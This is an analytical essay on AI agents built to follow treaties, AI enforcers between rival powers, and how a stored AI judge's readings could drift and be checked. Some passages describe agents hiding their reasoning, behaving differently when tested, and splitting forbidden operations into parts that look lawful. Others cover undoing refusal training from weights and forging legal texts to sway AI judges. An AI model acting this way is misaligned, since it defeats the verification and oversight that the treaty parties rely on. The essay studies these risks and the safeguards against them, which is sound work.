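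It is uncertain how well a model can do this work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue a fictional international case. The entries earned average to superior marks, some nearly perfect, though judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis tested models on customary law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the right method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning showed that they had relied on a general search that included reports from non-profit groups. An agent that followed states' later practice this way might mistake a campaigner's view for a government's. Today's models are much stronger, but a better answer does not prove that the model used the right method.

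Even an agent with perfect records will meet clauses that have several reasonable readings. A neutral judge would look for the best reading, while a government's lawyers often pick a defensible one that suits their employer. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that governments would deploy agents that took no account of their interests. Two countries' agents might therefore each read the same clause in their own country's favour. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the parties could overlook minor differences. But governments seldom fight over clear clauses, so each side would most need assurance that the other's agent will follow the treaty when a clause is unclear, and that is when the assurance would be weakest.

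### Adding a tribunal

The parties can also write their own rules of interpretation, because the Vienna Convention lets them give a term a special meaning. They could define "self-replication", for example, which has no settled meaning in international law. Since agents can search very long documents, the treaty could set separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables. But diplomats would have to negotiate those details, and a longer text has more places where one clause can contradict another.

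No text covers every case, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could create a tribunal with final authority to interpret it. The tribunal would rule on both actual and hypothetical incidents, so that agents had guidance before a difficult case arose. In the example, it could decide in the treaty's first year whether dormant code counts as an attack. Agents could extrapolate from its rulings as they accumulated, and their interpretations would still rest on human judgement.

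Relying on a tribunal would settle many differences between agents, but it would also make a lot depend on a few people. If the tribunal moved too far from what the governments wanted, they might leave the treaty. Governments formally kept a power to interpret the World Trade Organization's founding treaty, but the organization's appeals body came to play a large part in interpreting it and later faced political opposition. Maas and Olasunkanmi still see some benefit in a tribunal that can change its mind, because the agents would not be permanently bound to a text written at one time.

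### Checking the agents and answering for their mistakes

A treaty-following agent reassures a rival only if the rival can confirm that the agent exists and that nobody has altered it. Inspectors could compare a deployed model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of an approved copy. They could also measure electricity use for signs of computation missing from the agent's written reasoning. Every agent could be required to connect regularly to a certified server, which would check a random sample of its legal judgements against those of an independent agent.

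These checks would have to continue for as long as the treaty lasted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A government would also have to show that it had no other agents running in a hidden data centre or under a private company's name. Each new model would need approval before it replaced an old one. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, since the limits are inside the software. But a government may object to inspections of software on its internal networks as much as to inspections of its bases.

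When an agent breaks the treaty, Maas and Olasunkanmi want the government that deployed it to be responsible. They rely on 2001 articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that set out when conduct counts as a state's own. Under these articles, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, and the rules do not depend on fault or intention. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that an agent's conduct counts as the state's because the agent depends completely on the state's computers, or because the state can direct it and switch it off. The state could also accept the agent's conduct as its own in the treaty.

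One difficulty is the Commission's comment that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that "some" does not mean "all", and that people still choose, instruct and deploy the agent. They advise against making the agent a legal person in international law, because the state could then blame the agent. They also want the treaty to name the agents it covers. Otherwise an agent might conclude that, because treaties bind only states, it is free to ignore this one.

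Maas and Olasunkanmi find the objections about an agent's reasoning hardest to answer. An agent may reach a conclusion for one reason and write down another, and training that penalises bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning while continuing the behaviour. They suggest that governments could test agents on many cases until both sides accepted the answers, even without knowing how the agents reached them. This is sensible, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. They also warn that a team of agents could divide a forbidden operation into parts, each of which looks lawful to the agent that carries it out.

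Supporters of these proposals often reply that human interpreters have the same weaknesses as AI systems. That is fair when negotiating records are missing or a clause is vague. It is less convincing for systematic mistakes, because thousands of copies of one model will make the same error at once, whereas human lawyers' errors vary. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves considered the agents of late 2025 too unreliable for the job and wrote with more capable ones in mind.

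### A government proposal with few details

A country whose agents never break a treaty still cannot know whether its rivals are keeping it. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had rejected a draft verification agreement for the convention in 2001 and had resisted such an agreement since.

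The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a writer who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, describes what happened next. The United States submitted no working paper. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Thomas DiNanno said AI could help by filling in the forms that members exchange, flagging worrying research and screening DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how officials would make sure such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

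Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that an AI system cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. The system could help them compare and interpret the information they already share. The proposal would therefore not give the convention anything close to an enforcer, even if the United States supplied the missing details.

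### Why rivals cannot bind themselves

A much more ambitious idea starts from the question of why two governments sometimes fight when war is costly and both should prefer a deal that reflects who would probably win. The political scientist James Fearon asked this in 1995. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a 2025 essay, summarises his two main reasons: governments have private information about their strength and resolve and gain by misrepresenting it, and they cannot commit to the deals they would like to make. Patell and Guest cite Robert Powell's 2006 work as the classic account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side has private information.

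In the essay's example, Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If they dispute land worth 100 units and a war would cost each of them 10, Strongland can expect 70 from a war (80 − 10) and Weakville 10 (20 − 10). Both would do better to split the land 80 to 20.

Now suppose Strongland will soon have AI that raises its chance of winning to 98 per cent. Next year Weakville could expect −8 from a war (2 − 10), so it would give up everything if Strongland demanded it. Strongland can promise today that it will never ask for more than 80, but next year it could gain another 20 by breaking the promise. Weakville foresees this, so if keeping its share for one year is worth little, it will fight now for an expected 10 rather than wait for nothing. Strongland loses too, because it expects 70 from war instead of getting 80.

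An outside enforcer could save the deal by punishing Strongland if it broke its promise. Let *d* be the probability that the enforcer detects a broken promise, *f* the probability that it wrongly finds one when Strongland has behaved, and *P* the penalty. Keeping the promise is worth 80 − *fP* to Strongland, and breaking it is worth 100 − *dP*. Strongland will keep it only if

(*d* − *f*) × *P* > 20

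An unreliable enforcer can be worse than none, no matter how harsh its penalties are. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a penalty of 23 is enough, and an honest Strongland loses only about 0.2 on average to false alarms. With rates of 50 and 30 per cent, the penalty must exceed 100, and an honest Strongland loses at least 30 on average to false alarms. The deal is then worth no more than 50 to it, so it would rather fight.

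### The case for an AI enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI could be this enforcer. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power fights a rising one while it still can. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. The American states and the members of the European Union built an authority over themselves, but no world body has had enough force, and enough trust from rival powers, to enforce agreements between those powers. The post, which its author labels speculative, suggests that an AI system with control of weapons could be strongly guaranteed to follow fixed rules indefinitely. It could also examine each side's secrets without revealing them to the other, which would address Fearon's other cause of war.

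The argument depends on rivals being able to verify the enforcer. The proposal concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave, that one side could sabotage a jointly trained model, and that somebody must verify each method of verification. It answers that rivals need only enough certainty to prefer the deal to the alternative, and that they could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's models or keep the weights in joint custody. That is a good answer for an agreement whose failure would do limited harm. But if the enforcer holds most of the world's weapons, the parties could lose everything because of a hidden flaw, so they would have to be very close to certain. The rivals could also choose a narrower agreement, with inspectors and no armed machine, so the enforcer has to be better than that as well as better than war.

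The post argues that leaders will come to trust such a system enough to accept it because AI will already run much of their armed forces and economies. The AI systems that a leader relies on would negotiate the deal and explain why it was worth taking. However, relying on a system does not show that it is reliable, and trusting one's own AI is not a reason to trust an enforcer that a rival helped to build. The Soviet leaders who approved Perimeter did not face this second problem, because they did not have to share the system with Washington.

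The author also expects that AI systems could find a bargain even between rivals with incompatible goals, because both would prefer a lottery to a damaging fight. In the example, Strongland and Weakville could draw lots for all the land with odds of 80 to 20. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war and would avoid losing 10. The author makes an exception for rivals who value each other's losses for their own sake, but considers such rivals unlikely. Setting the odds is a harder problem because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. The loser must also hand over the land after the draw, so the enforcer has to be in place before the lottery can replace the war.

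The post is least convincing on permanence. Its author expects small agreements to lead to larger ones until everyone gives up military power for good, reasoning that if a deal acceptable to all exists, everyone would rather make it permanent than leave the balance of power open to challenge. But a country that expects to grow stronger has reason to prefer a short agreement and a better one later. Cases that nobody had imagined would also eventually arise under a permanent rule, which is why Maas and Olasunkanmi value a tribunal that can change its mind. The American union is also a doubtful precedent for peaceful permanence, since it took a civil war to settle whether states could leave.

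Another reason the author worries about permanence is that a settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it. If those people had bad aims, the enforcer would preserve those aims. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than to countries, the leaders of the great powers could take everything from everyone else and make that permanent too. The parties could leave some matters open, such as cultural change, but only if they wanted to. An enforcer that worked perfectly would make a bad settlement worse, because nobody could ever undo it.

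A commenter on the post warned that, as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become intolerable before anyone reaches an agreement, "and the situation ends in fire". The commenter asked why AI would improve cooperation faster than it raised the risk that one side takes everything. The post acknowledges that faster change makes commitments harder, and that one country may gain a decisive lead while others are still negotiating. But its argument relies on higher stakes pushing governments towards a deal, and in the example higher stakes push Weakville towards war. The enforcer would have to be ready and trusted before Weakville's chance to fight ran out. Nobody knows whether it would be, and researchers disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is.

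### Showing restraint without a shared enforcer

Patell and Guest address the same danger without giving an AI system authority over rival powers. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are unsure whether AI will ever make such domination possible, but a government might attack first if it believes AI will.

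The simplest model resembles the deal between Strongland and Weakville. An aggressive American government would gain *V* from domination and lose *m* by breaking a promise of restraint, so the promise holds only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Damage to the country's reputation is unlikely to make *m* that large. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a country that dominates the world needs other countries' goodwill less. Spending money now to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too, to avoid being attacked while it finished building its AI.

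A government's intentions can also change, since one president's sincere promise doesn't bind the next. Patell and Guest therefore consider several modest measures that could be combined. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide its AI models, an idea they compare to treaty-following AI. It could also give Congress more control over the use of force. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. That wording might not cover a strike by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

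More speculative measures would impose the penalty automatically or make an attack impossible:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would contain locks that opened only after an enemy attack, so nobody could use them to strike first.
- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike would shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres.

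Each would be hard to build and harder to get approved. A shield has to detect an attack, but its owner could fake one to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. A lock that depends only on location is easier to trust, because it requires knowing where the weapon is rather than who started the war. Penalties may also become less effective. If AI made the United States vastly richer, the country might not care about chips that had once been worth a fortune.

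Restraint looks more achievable if adversaries are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI-enabled domination is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then use it. The combined chance of disaster is 18 per cent. If the rival would lose 100 in the disaster and 15 in a preventive war, it will attack, because its expected loss from waiting is 18. Measures that lowered the chance of use to 40 per cent would cut that expected loss to 12, and the rival would wait. The numbers are invented, but they show why imperfect reassurance might be enough. The reassurance might not have to last either, because the rival may expect to catch up.

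This makes restraint more practical than an armed AI enforcer, at least at first. The United States could begin alone and correct a badly designed measure later. But the same freedom would let it abandon the measure, which is what the rival fears.

### Who would decide a disputed breach

All these proposals need somebody, or something, to decide whether a breach has taken place.

| Proposal | What sets off the response | Who or what decides first | Still unsettled |
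|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agent | Too high a risk that an action breaks the treaty | The agent, using any tribunal rulings | Who appoints the tribunal, who can bring a case, and what agents do until it rules |
| AI enforcer | A broken agreement | The AI system | Whether anyone can appeal or stop a mistaken punishment |
| Escrow | An American attack on a rival | The country that holds the chips | How the United States could contest a seizure |
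| Active shields | An enemy attack | The weapon's own software | Whose definition of an attack it uses |
| Automatic degradation | Evidence of an American first strike | The automatic mechanism | Who checks the evidence, and whether anyone has an override |

Maas and Olasunkanmi come closest to an answer with their tribunal, though they leave open what principles it should apply. It would also do little about a cyberattack that nobody can attribute, because a ruling on what "attack" means doesn't establish whose agent carried one out.

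Patell and Guest ask whether automatic degradation, like the Iran snapback, should include a way to halt the punishment. An override might let a dominant country escape the penalty, but a false alarm could be disastrous without one. They do not choose between the two. *Freeing Thucydides* leaves the details of the deal to the AI systems and does not discuss appeals or overrides.

The American attempt to use the snapback in 2020 shows the kind of dispute an AI enforcer would face. Governments disagreed about whether a country that had left the deal could still invoke the snapback, and more accurate sensors would not have settled that question. An AI enforcer would have had to choose one reading and act on it, and if it controlled the weapons, the governments that disagreed could not have ignored its decision.

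## Keeping an enforcer's interpretation stable, and correcting it

An AI enforcer that had ruled on the word "participant" in the Iran dispute of 2020 would have had to interpret it again in 2025. Governments could have relied on the first ruling only if they expected the enforcer to keep that interpretation unless it had a good reason to change it.

### Storing the judge along with the rule

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe how an institution could keep its interpretation of a rule stable for a very long time. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One of their examples is an institution that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

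A written rule records too little of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology has created. With AGI, the founders of an institution could store a mind as well as a text. It might be a detailed digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing borderline cases with the founders. The institution would then use it as a judge:

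1. When a case is unclear, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original judge, which earlier cases have had no chance to change.
2. The copy learns only the facts it needs for this case.
3. In important cases, several copies hear the evidence and arguments in different orders and then compare their conclusions.
4. Copies that know less about the case check the decisions of copies that know more.
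5. The AI systems that do the everyday work follow the judge's rulings and ask for a new one when they meet something unfamiliar.

Keeping the stored judge intact is relatively easy, because computers can hold several copies and correct each one by majority vote. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid. They are less sure that the judge's values would stay stable while it learned, because an AI system may not keep its values separate from its other knowledge.

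Some evidence supports starting afresh each time. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7 per cent of questions about safety and moral dilemmas. A restart would undo such changes. But a fresh judge still has to read the case file, and reading also changed the models' answers. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to political questions after reading long texts on politics. All six models in this part of the study changed fewer answers when they looked for material themselves than when they read what the researchers gave them, so whoever compiles the file may have a lot of influence over the judge.

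Anthropic already stores old models, though for other reasons. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still withdraws old models from use, because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A treaty that relied on a stored model as its judge would need somebody to pay for running it, and a plan in case the company closed.

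Finnveden and colleagues also warn that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, in which case constantly resetting them could do great harm.

### Old words and new facts

An exact copy of a judge preserves what the judge thought about the world it knew, but its rule may refer to things that later turn out to be different or to have no clear counterpart. Finnveden and colleagues cite an early study of this problem, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In its example, a simple program models its world as a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. When the program updates its model to a corridor with five positions, its goal is still defined in terms of the old model.

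De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the two maps that best preserves what the program would see and where each move would take it. The old right-hand end becomes the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. But the new third position corresponds about equally to the old second and third. If the original goal was to stand in the second position from the left, the translated goal would give the new second position a full score and the new third position about half. The original goal doesn't determine whether half a score should count as success.

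Lawyers have argued about the same difficulty for much longer. *The Fixation Thesis*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, argues that the context in which a text is written fixes its meaning. Reading an old letter as if its author had written it today would look like deliberate misunderstanding. In an essay for Brookings, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig stresses that readings of a constitution also depend on what judges take for granted and so never argue about. When those assumptions change, the law can change even though the text stays the same.

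These views conflict less than they seem to. A word can keep its original meaning and still apply to different things as the facts change. Storing a copy of the judge helps preserve that meaning, because the copy retains what the founders meant. It doesn't help much when two possible meanings used to give the same answer and now give different ones, because the founders never had to choose between them.

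### Three signs of drift, tried on a training cap

Suppose a treaty bans any "single training run" of more than 10²⁴ operations. This is the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but the supposed treaty lacks that draft's separate cap on further training. The supposed treaty's drafters take it for granted that a run happens in one data centre over a few weeks. Years later, a developer trains a model at six sites for four months, with each site performing 10²³ operations a month. At the end of each month, the developer merges the sites' work into one model, and all six sites continue training from it.

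| What the judge counts as a single run | Operations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One site for one month | 1 × 10²³ | Allowed |
| One site for all four months | 4 × 10²³ | Allowed |
| All six sites for one month | 6 × 10²³ | Allowed |
| All six sites for all four months | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 times the cap |

A judge that used to count sites separately and now counts them together may have drifted, or it may have learned how the new method works. Finnveden and colleagues say that how to tell the difference depends on the institution's goal. They give three possible signs of drift and a way to check for each.

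The simplest check is whether the judge contradicts what the founders wrote. If they stated their aim clearly enough, any sensible person would notice that the judge is now pursuing a different one. Suppose they wrote that sites contributing to one model are conducting one run, however long it takes. A judge that allowed the six-site project would contradict them, and people could see this without understanding AI. But the check doesn't help where the founders wrote nothing on the point, and those cases are the most likely to be unclear. It can also flag the wrong judge. If the founders defined a run as continuous training at one facility, a judge that added up all six sites would contradict them, even though its reading does more to prevent a dangerous model.

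Another sign is that a less informed copy, given a short, accurate account of what the informed copy decided, is confident that the decision breaks a rule it never wanted broken. For example, the informed copy might have ruled on 40 projects. The first merged its sites' work every hour, and the informed copy counted it as one run. Each later project merged a little less often, until the informed copy came to treat monthly merging as separate runs. A copy that had not followed those cases might object as soon as it heard that a developer had used 2.4 times the permitted computation to build one model. This is a good check on the step-by-step tolerance that Vaughan described at NASA.

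However, it depends heavily on who writes the account. "Six sites each stayed under the cap and combined their work once a month" is also accurate, and the same copy might approve it. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that leaving out details can make a good decision sound terrible. They would either define a faithful summary strictly or require the less informed copy to be very sure before it objects. The second option would let milder drift through.

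Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, show how much one-sided information can sway a model's decisions. They gave models 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Each model decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument for the other side. Large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reversed their decision in 7 to 19 per cent of trials. The openly available Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, reversed in 93 per cent. The decisions of a supervisor this easy to persuade would mostly reflect the views of whoever briefed it.

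Less informed copies also can't distinguish drift in the judge's interpretation from a change based on evidence they lack. The informed judge might have good evidence that monthly merging produces only weak models, and a brief summary may not convey it. And if both copies share a mistaken belief, comparing their judgments won't reveal it.

The last sign is a verdict that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the evidence. To test for this, half the copies could start with the network records, which show the sites merging their work, and the other half with the sites' six separate contracts. If the first group found one run and the second found six, the order would have influenced the result. Suttle and Lillis ran a similar test with arguments from both sides. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11 to 18 per cent of trials with the large commercial models, and in 58 per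 cent with GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with order, because the models were not fully consistent even on identical input. Without any arguments, GPT-5.1 on its low reasoning setting gave its usual answer 89 per cent of the time. Two identical runs would therefore disagree in 11 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on whether a few cases caused most of the inconsistency. Reversing the order changed 14 per cent of its decisions, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so identical runs would disagree in at most 6 per cent of cases, but reversing the order changed 18 per cent. That looks like a real effect of order, unless the arguments made the model less consistent. An institution that used this test would also need to repeat each case in the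 same order, or it would mistake ordinary inconsistency for drift.

Varying the order in which copies of the stored judge read the file can't reveal an error that every copy makes. If the judge treats a run as something that happens in one building, all the copies may count six runs whatever the order, and a majority vote would only make that wrong answer look more reliable.

Judges from different developers might expose such errors. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models decide whether AI responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. On the five most disputed rules, the models generally agreed more when they all had to use the same method of interpretation. But the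 methods included both a narrow and a broad reading, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. Five judges could therefore agree that the developer had done nothing wrong if they all read "single" narrowly, or that it had broken the treaty if they all read it broadly.

### When the original reading was wrong

Courts have sometimes kept an old reading for too long. *Translation*, a set of teaching materials from Open Casebook, uses the American case *Olmstead* as an example of a court declining to apply an old protection in a new context. Federal agents had tapped telephone lines without entering the suspects' property. The Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches, and in 1928 the Supreme Court held that the wiretaps were not a search. The Court abandoned that approach in 1967. If the country had stored the 1928 majority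 and restarted it for every new case, the judges who changed the law in 1967 would have had no say.

A stored judge could also protect its founders' interests even if nobody tampered with it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping extensive data about the founders so that the judge can predict what they would have thought about a new case. If two governments with most of the world's chips had written the training cap, they might well have wanted unclear cases decided in a way that kept them ahead. A judge that predicted this correctly would favour them for as long as the treaty lasted. Finnveden and colleagues warn that making bad values permanent could be an existential catastrophe, and note that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence.

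Finnveden and colleagues also observe that an institution could keep incoherent values stable "simply by preventing philosophical progress". If an argument kept changing its judges' minds, the institution could train a weaker AI system to recognise that argument and stop it from reaching them. It could also settle difficult cases with a poor but tolerable answer, or halt technological change so that new cases never arose. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse to investigate such questions. In the training example, an institution could ban research on merging work from several sites. MIRI's draft already restricts some research into training methods, though for a different reason. An institution could therefore issue identical rulings for centuries either because its rule was sound or because nobody had been free to question it.

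The case for stability is still strong for some rules. People may want certain basic rights to last, and without some stability a later government could impose bad values permanently. Small errors may also matter little. A ban on weapons of mass destruction works well enough if the judge enforcing it stops every flagrant use and rarely interferes with ordinary life, even if the judge decides a few borderline cases differently than the ban's founders would have.

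Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution changes only through sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is much better than a judge that nobody can correct. But somebody still has to decide whether a vote was valid and who was entitled to take part, and the dispute over the word "participant" was about that kind of question.

### What each safeguard fixes and costs

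He and colleagues point out that legal systems limit inconsistent interpretation with devices such as binding precedent, appeals, agency rules that clarify vague laws, and amendment by legislatures. They find few counterparts in how developers train AI systems to follow written principles. Still, nearly every safeguard an AI enforcer would need has a precedent somewhere.

| Safeguard | What it helps to fix | What it costs | Working instance |
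|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning decided cases on every new version | Unnoticed changes in the judge | People must label the cases and keep the labels current | Suttle and Lillis reran earlier prompts after Google withdrew a model |
| Published reasons | Verdicts that ignore evidence | Time, and sometimes secrecy | Court judgments |
| Appeal to a separate body | Wrong decisions in single cases | Delay, and a dispute over who appoints the body | Courts that hear appeals over speeding charges |
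| Delay before irreversible action | Harm from false alarms | Time for a violator to finish or hide | The DAO's waiting period |
| Expiry date | Rules that nobody would adopt again | The rule may lapse when parties can't agree | The Iran resolution's ten-year limit |
| Amendment by the parties | A rule that was wrong or no longer fits | Parties may weaken it for their own benefit | New thresholds for American circuit breakers |

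Rerunning decided cases would take the least effort of these for the training cap. Once the parties had ruled on the six-site project, every new version of the judge would have to give the same answer before it replaced the old one. This is essentially Li's method of fixed anchors, applied before the change instead of afterwards. The parties would also have to review the answers as training methods changed.

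Published reasons can expose a bad verdict even when the judge misses its own mistake. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied AI judges that chose a side when the evidence was mixed, even though their instructions allowed them to favour neither. In one test, the judges first had to list the evidence for and against a claim. Most of them usually listed the opposing evidence and then ruled against it, so a reader could see the evidence they had overruled. Two openly available models did so in only 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases. Suttle and Lillis also found that a model's final answer sometimes contradicted the reasoning above it. Reasons are most useful if somebody compares them with the verdict and has the power to act on a mismatch.

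An appeal provides that power, as long as the appeal body isn't another copy of the same judge. The appeal body won't always find an answer everyone accepts. Suttle and Lillis chose their cases because experienced appeal judges had disagreed about them, but a majority still settled each one. For an enforcer with severe penalties, it may be enough that the final decision comes from people both sides helped choose.

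A waiting period leaves time for an appeal, as it did for The DAO's members, whose stolen ether stayed locked for weeks. But a month's delay would let the six-site developer perform another 6 × 10²³ operations. The enforcer could prevent this by switching the chips off immediately, which is reversible, and waiting 30 days before anyone destroys them. An owner found innocent would lose a month of work but keep the hardware.

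An expiry date means the parties must agree again if they want to keep a rule. This helps when the rule has outlived its purpose, but it is dangerous when the parties still need the rule and have stopped cooperating. New START, for example, lapsed without a successor. Governments can also disagree about whether a rule has expired, as they still do about the Iran resolution. A treaty with an end date should therefore state what happens to any enforcement already under way on that day.

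AI judges must apply the version of a rule that is in force, and they are particularly vulnerable to false information about which version that is. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, correct or extend one another. They altered the legal texts they gave the models, for example by changing when a rule took effect. The models tended to rely on the altered texts, although their instructions allowed them to disregard misleading material, and larger models were more prone to this. Someone who wanted to escape a cap might find it easier to forge an amendment than to hide a data centre, so the parties would have to authenticate the treaty's text as well as the records of later practice.

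Amendment is the safeguard best suited to correcting the founders' own mistakes, since the other measures mostly keep a judge faithful to the existing rule. It works best when the parties can't easily exempt themselves the way Congress did with its budget scorecards. The council voting rules in MIRI's two drafts are meant to allow corrections without making exemptions easy. A stored judge complicates amendment because it was built to preserve the old rule, so the parties would have to test it on the new wording before relying on it.

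For the training cap, they could replace "a single training run" with "all training that contributes to one model within two years". That would cover the six sites and remove any advantage from spreading the work over four months. But if the developer had started from a model that a stranger published a year earlier, the judge would then have to decide whether the stranger's operations counted towards the cap.
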